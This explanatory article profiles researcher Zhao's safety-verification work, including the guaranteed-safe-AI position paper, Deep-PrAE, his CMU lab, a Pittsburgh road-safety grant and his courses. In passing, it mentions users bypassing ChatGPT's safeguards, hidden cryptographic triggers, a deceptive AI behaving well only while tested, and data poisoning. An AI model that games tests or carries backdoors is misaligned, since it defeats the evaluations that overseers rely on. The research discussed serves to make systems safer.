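Zhao co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which called for numerical safety guarantees for AI systems in general. It argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Zhao is listed 14th, as one of nine "contributing" authors, after two lead authors and six core ones. The paper does not describe his contribution.

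The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof that the system meets it or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

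The authors argue against relying on tests alone, first because testers can overlook serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Relying on tests also means assuming that the system will face similar conditions in use. Human drivers, for example, might become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they are used to them, and a deceptive AI system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

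Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a vehicle that drives a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles. That is generous, because 95% confidence in that rate would take about three million miles without a failure. They would keep testing as one layer of protection among several.

For self-driving cars, they suggest using a "rulebook" as the specification, with some rules taking priority over others. The world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the people nearby, with some parts learned from data and others written by experts. While the car drives, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still held. If an assumption was about to fail, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core safety rules. They only outline this design and report no test of it.

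Deep-PrAE can be read as a small working example of the same scheme, although the paper does not make this claim. Its world model is the simulator together with the probability distribution of human behavior, its specification is that the cars must not collide within a minute, and its verifier is the classifier combined with importance sampling. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and puts a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Deep-PrAE falls short of level 9 because its bound holds only with a chosen confidence and only if monotonicity holds. It is closer to a weaker option in the paper's definition, an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computing power increases.

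The two differ most in how they treat errors in the world model. Deep-PrAE is conservative about which cases are dangerous, but like the Michigan method it takes the distribution of human behavior as given, and its bound does not allow for errors in that distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its own uncertainty, for example by covering a range of possible human behavior and requiring the system to be safe across all of it.

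Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objected that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of formal rules, and that software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, replies that a model must be correct but need not be exact. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a guarantee that needs only the limit will still hold. If observations don't match the model, a monitor can switch the system to a safer mode.

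The reply answers the demand for complete knowledge, but a correct limit can still be too loose to be useful. A model that allowed for everything human drivers might do would include swerving head-on into the car at the last moment, and no car could be proved safe against that. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted, called the agenda "vaporware" in a comment on the reply and asked for a demonstration. Zhao's results suggest that this would be difficult, since the Deep-PrAE bound was 14 times too high even for a small image classifier facing a single, fully known kind of noise.

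A formula in the position paper shows how accurate the model must be. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, an error rate of one in a million leaves about a 3.5% chance each hour that the guarantee no longer applies. Human drivers crash far less often than that, so such a guarantee could not show that the car was safer than a human driver.

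In 2026 guaranteed safe AI is still a research agenda, and developers rely mainly on testing and monitoring for their most capable models. The verifier has become more feasible since the paper came out. The paper predicted that AI would make formal proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. A machine-checked proof can establish that a car is safe if other drivers behave as the world model assumes, but checking that assumption still takes data from real roads.

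## The Safe AI Lab: people, teaching and projects

Besides measuring rare failures, Zhao's lab now teaches robots to handle objects, builds digital models of people, and studies fairness and privacy. The lab does not publish a founding date, but it probably formed when Zhao moved to CMU in the fall of 2018, since Deep-PrAE's lead author, Arief, says his doctoral research there began that year.

### From vehicles to general-purpose AI

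The CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Safe AI Lab* page still carries an older mission statement, in which the lab promises "reliable, explainable, verifiable, and good-for-all" learning methods for consequential uses in uncertain and changing environments. The statement does not mention cars, so the lab never officially limited itself to testing vehicles. But an older homepage, copied by the web index NetAtlas (2024), listed autonomous vehicles first, before trustworthy AI, among the research areas for which the lab was known.

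The current mission on the CMU Safe AI Lab's website is to "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale." A generalist is a single system that can do many kinds of tasks. Building one makes Zhao's original problem harder, because his methods need a probability distribution of the situations a machine will meet. His team could describe a cut-in with three variables, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a general-purpose robot might encounter in a hospital.

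The lab groups its research under four themes. "Trustworthy AI Generalist" is about systems that still work in environments that were not part of their training. "AI Safety" covers decisions under critical constraints. "Critical Digital Twins" uses generative AI to build simulated copies of real things and places when data is scarce. "Physical AI" applies the lab's methods to transportation and healthcare.

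Digital twins are the theme closest to the Michigan work. In his course on trustworthy AI, Zhao divided the methods for building them into data-driven methods, which learn from recordings and generate similar examples, and adversarial methods, which search for failures. He counted importance sampling and splitting among the adversarial methods.

For the safety theme, the same course teaches a standard formulation called the constrained Markov decision process. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt earns a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing harm. If *R* is the average reward and *C* the average cost, the aim is to

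maximize *R* subject to *C* ≤ *d*

where *d* is the most harm the designers will accept. One common solution, the Lagrangian method, trains the system to maximize *R* − *λ*(*C* − *d*). The training program raises the penalty *λ* while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

Because the limit applies to an average, a system can meet it and still occasionally do something terrible. The average is also hard to check when harm is rare. Suppose a crash counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and *d* is one in a million. For a system right at the limit, estimating *C* to within about 10% takes 100 crashes, or 100 million attempts. This is the same counting problem as in Zhao's dissertation. The course also covers barrier functions, which define a set of safe states and rule out actions that would take the system outside it. These constrain every action instead of the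 average, but they require a good model of how the machine moves.

The lab's website lists one postdoctoral researcher, ten doctoral students and three master's students. None of the doctoral students mentions vehicles as an interest. Yihang Yao works on safe reinforcement learning, Yuyou Zhang on robots for acute care, William Jongwon Han on digital twins of people, and Haohong Lin on causal reasoning in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. The list looks out of date, since two of the master's students were already teaching assistants in early 2022, but the shift away from vehicles is clear enough.

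*Human2LocoMan*, a 2025 paper from the lab, covers training four-legged robots to manipulate objects, starting with human data. The paper and a dataset appear on Hugging Face's *CMU Safe AI Lab* page. This research concerns what a robot can learn to do, which is a separate problem from estimating how often such a robot would hurt someone.

### Former members and industry partners

Arief stayed closest to the original problem. He took a master's degree at Michigan and worked at its Transportation Research Institute on planning where to deploy prototype automated vehicles. He then continued with the subject at CMU, where Zhao supervised his doctorate from 2018 to 2023. His thesis, *Certifiable Evaluation for Safe Intelligent Autonomy*, had the same aim as the Deep-PrAE papers. In 2023 he joined Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher, where he continued to work on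 efficient safety evaluation and combined it with methods for planning safe actions.

Wenhao Ding worked on generating dangerous driving scenarios. He co-wrote Deep-PrAE and was first author of *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2023), with Zhao, Arief and others. According to his NVIDIA profile, he received his CMU doctorate in 2024 and is a research scientist in the company's autonomous vehicle group. He still lists scenario generation first among his interests.

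Mengdi Xu studied how robots can adapt to new tasks. Her subjects include distributionally robust reinforcement learning, which trains a system to perform acceptably across a range of possible conditions, not only the most likely ones. This is relevant to the Michigan method, which relies on a single model of traffic. Tsinghua University's *Xu Mengdi* page lists her as an assistant professor, after a CMU doctorate in 2024 and a postdoctoral position at Stanford. Her dissertation won the mechanical engineering department's prize for the year. Neither her profile nor Ding's lists a doctoral adviser.

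Zhao has worked with Google Brain, Amazon, Ford, Uber, IBM, Adobe, Bosch, Toyota and Rolls-Royce, according to the CMU Robotics Institute, whose list does not include the results of these partnerships. While at CMU, his student Xu did research at the Toyota Research Institute in 2021, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in 2022 and Google DeepMind in 2023.

Arief's work at Bosch in 2021 led to a tool that made extra training images of rare traffic signs. It used a model that stores different features of an image separately, so a program can, for instance, change the lighting without changing the symbol. A classifier that has seen very few examples of a sign is likely to misread it, so the tool was an attempt to fix the kind of weakness that his evaluation methods measure. Placements like these may have been separate from the lab's own agreements with the companies, and they are weak evidence that industry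 has adopted the lab's methods.

The academic collaborations are better documented. Henry Lam, from Zhao's doctoral committee, continued to work with him as a co-author of the CMU papers on rare events. Arief and Zhao wrote a 2018 paper with Peter Glynn, a simulation specialist at Stanford, on how to test pre-production automated vehicles safely on public streets. Bo Li, who studies AI security, co-authored Ding's survey.

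### The Pittsburgh road-safety project

Zhao's best-documented project outside the university concerns streets and only indirectly the vehicles on them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY24 Planning and Demonstration Awards by State* (2024) lists a $1,320,000 grant to the City of Pittsburgh from the federal Safe Streets and Roads for All program. The city was the lead applicant, and the award is in a category for demonstrations and supplemental planning.

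When Carnegie Mellon University announced the project in October 2024, it described a road safety audit, a street design manual, quick-build projects and a community ambassador program, all in support of Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating traffic deaths. Zhao was to analyze the city's streets with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and identify the intersections most dangerous to drivers and pedestrians. He would then help officials test new designs. The results were to inform upgrades by the end of 2026.

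Finding dangerous intersections is another rare-event problem. Suppose one intersection averages a serious crash every ten years and another averages one every five. Over five years, the first has about a 61% chance of no serious crashes, and the second about 37%. The more dangerous intersection will have more serious crashes than the safer one only about 47% of the time. Otherwise, the two will tie or the safer one will look worse.

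Simulation could help fill this gap. Zhao called language models "very scalable" and "very powerful" for gathering data and simulating traffic, and said more data would let the team include rare events and vulnerable road users. He also planned to have language models analyze the results, which he considered new in transportation. The announcement does not explain what information about a street the models would receive or how the team would check the models' conclusions.

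The team planned to use SafeBench, its open-source platform for testing driving software in a detailed simulator. SafeBench measures how AI models perform in standard sets of hazardous situations. Auditing a street would instead require testing the same simulated drivers on different street designs. The ranking of designs will then depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave, which was also the weak point of the Michigan crash rates. A language model may be able to generate plausible behavior that nobody has recorded, such as a child running out from behind a particular bus stop, but estimating how often that happens requires data from the street.

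The project has moved slowly. The City of Pittsburgh's *Vision Zero Summit Recap*, a summary of an October 2025 meeting, described the federal money as "under contract" and said the city had yet to set up the ambassador program. Its listed achievements include better sharing of data on serious crashes and driver training for city employees, but no AI analysis of intersections. The city planned red-light cameras at six intersections in 2026, but the recap does not connect them to Zhao's work.

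By early March 2026, Pittsburgh City Council (2026) was considering a resolution to authorize a contract with CMU for the Safe Streets project. The university would receive up to $200,000 over three years and contribute another $200,000 in kind. The resolution does not name Zhao, though it presumably covers his part. The cash equals about 15% of the $1.3 million federal award that the university's announcement associated with him, so most of that award would go elsewhere. A three-year contract signed in 2026 would run into 2029, so it is doubtful that the analysis could guide many upgrades by the end of 2026. It is also unclear whether the team has identified any intersections yet.

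### Teaching

According to the lab's website, Zhao's goal for a decade of teaching is to produce 10 future professors, train 100 industry professionals through sponsored projects, and teach 1,000 students in classrooms. The website's description of his progress is ambiguous: "I am 70% x 78% x 58.4% away from the goal." Read literally, this means he has produced 3 professors, trained 22 professionals and taught 416 students. If the percentages are how far he has come, the numbers are 7, 78 and 584. Seven professors would be a lot for a lab that began around 2018, which slightly favors the literal reading, but the website doesn't give a date for the figures or a starting year for the decade.

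Zhao's main course on safety is Trustworthy AI, a graduate course that the lab describes as fundamental to CMU's AI engineering curriculum and the most sought-after in the program. According to CMU Safe AI Lab's *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2022* (2022), the course aims to give students an overview of a fast-moving field early enough to choose a specialty, and to have them practice every stage of research, from writing a proposal to reviewing other people's papers.

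The 27 sessions started with how neural networks work and how people attack them. An attacker can poison a model by corrupting its training data, or evade it by altering an input, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. Later lectures covered defenses, reinforcement learning and the constrained methods described above, then generating dangerous scenarios and certifying systems. The last few weeks covered changes in conditions after training, privacy and fairness. Only a few sessions were about rare-event estimation, the subject Zhao became known for.

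Modern Control for Robotics is a more traditional engineering course. According to CMU Safe AI Lab's *24-677 Modern Control for Robotics, Fall 2021* (2021), it teaches students to control linear systems, which they can describe with fairly simple equations. They learn to determine whether a system is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer it to any state, and observable, meaning that its measurements reveal its state. They also learn to prove that a system is stable and to design controllers, which they program in Python and test in a robot simulator.

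An engineer can often prove that a controller for a linear system will behave well, provided that the equations describe the real machine. Neural networks rarely allow such proofs, which is why Trustworthy AI spends so much time on attacks, testing and certification. The control course ends with a lecture on using model-based methods in AI and machine learning.

Zhao also helped start AI for Humanities, an undergraduate course with no prerequisites. The syllabus, *82-183 AI for Global Humanities, Spring 2024* (2024), organized it around education, artistic creation, and sustainable societies and the environment. For the final project, students built a generator that used photographs of a visitor's favorite paintings at the Carnegie Museum of Art to produce a new picture in a similar style. By fall 2025, the first module covered language models and second-language learning, according to Carnegie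 Mellon University's *AI for Humanities* listing.

Accounts of Zhao's role in the course differ. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Course Harnesses AI To Kindle Creativity*, he partnered with Gang Liu and Ting Su, who teach Chinese studies, to introduce it. In a version of the same article for the languages department, Landram and Richters (2024) name Liu and Su as the teachers and Zhao as a guest lecturer throughout the semester. Both could be true if he helped plan the course and left most of the teaching to the other two.

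### What Zhao says safe deployment requires

Zhao has mostly commented on deployment briefly in public, often while announcing a course or a grant. In the abstract of his NSF project, he said his long-term goal was to "safely deploy AI in the physical world" and called for rigorous and efficient evaluation before the "upcoming massive deployment of AI autonomy". According to his Robotics Institute profile, trustworthy AI should be safe, robust, generalizable, explainable, verifiable and human-centric. His own methods mainly address safety and verification, and don't explain why a system made a decision.

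Zhao has also argued for changing both the vehicle and its surroundings. He said the Pittsburgh project opened a way to explore how streets could be made safer both now and "when humans will share the road with AVs." People discussing AI safety often miss this approach. A wider view at a corner or a slower street prevents some crashes whether a person or a machine is driving, and engineers can build either one without understanding a neural network.

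In comments on the humanities course, Zhao said he wanted students to know that AI "isn't just this magic tool" and that its limits call for care to prevent misuse. He also thought that talk of aligning AI with human values tends to overlook "the inherent diversity of human perspectives." He did not develop the point, but it applies to his own field. A method such as Deep-PrAE can test whether a crash rate is below a chosen limit, but the people who share the road may disagree about what that limit should be and how to weigh a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's.
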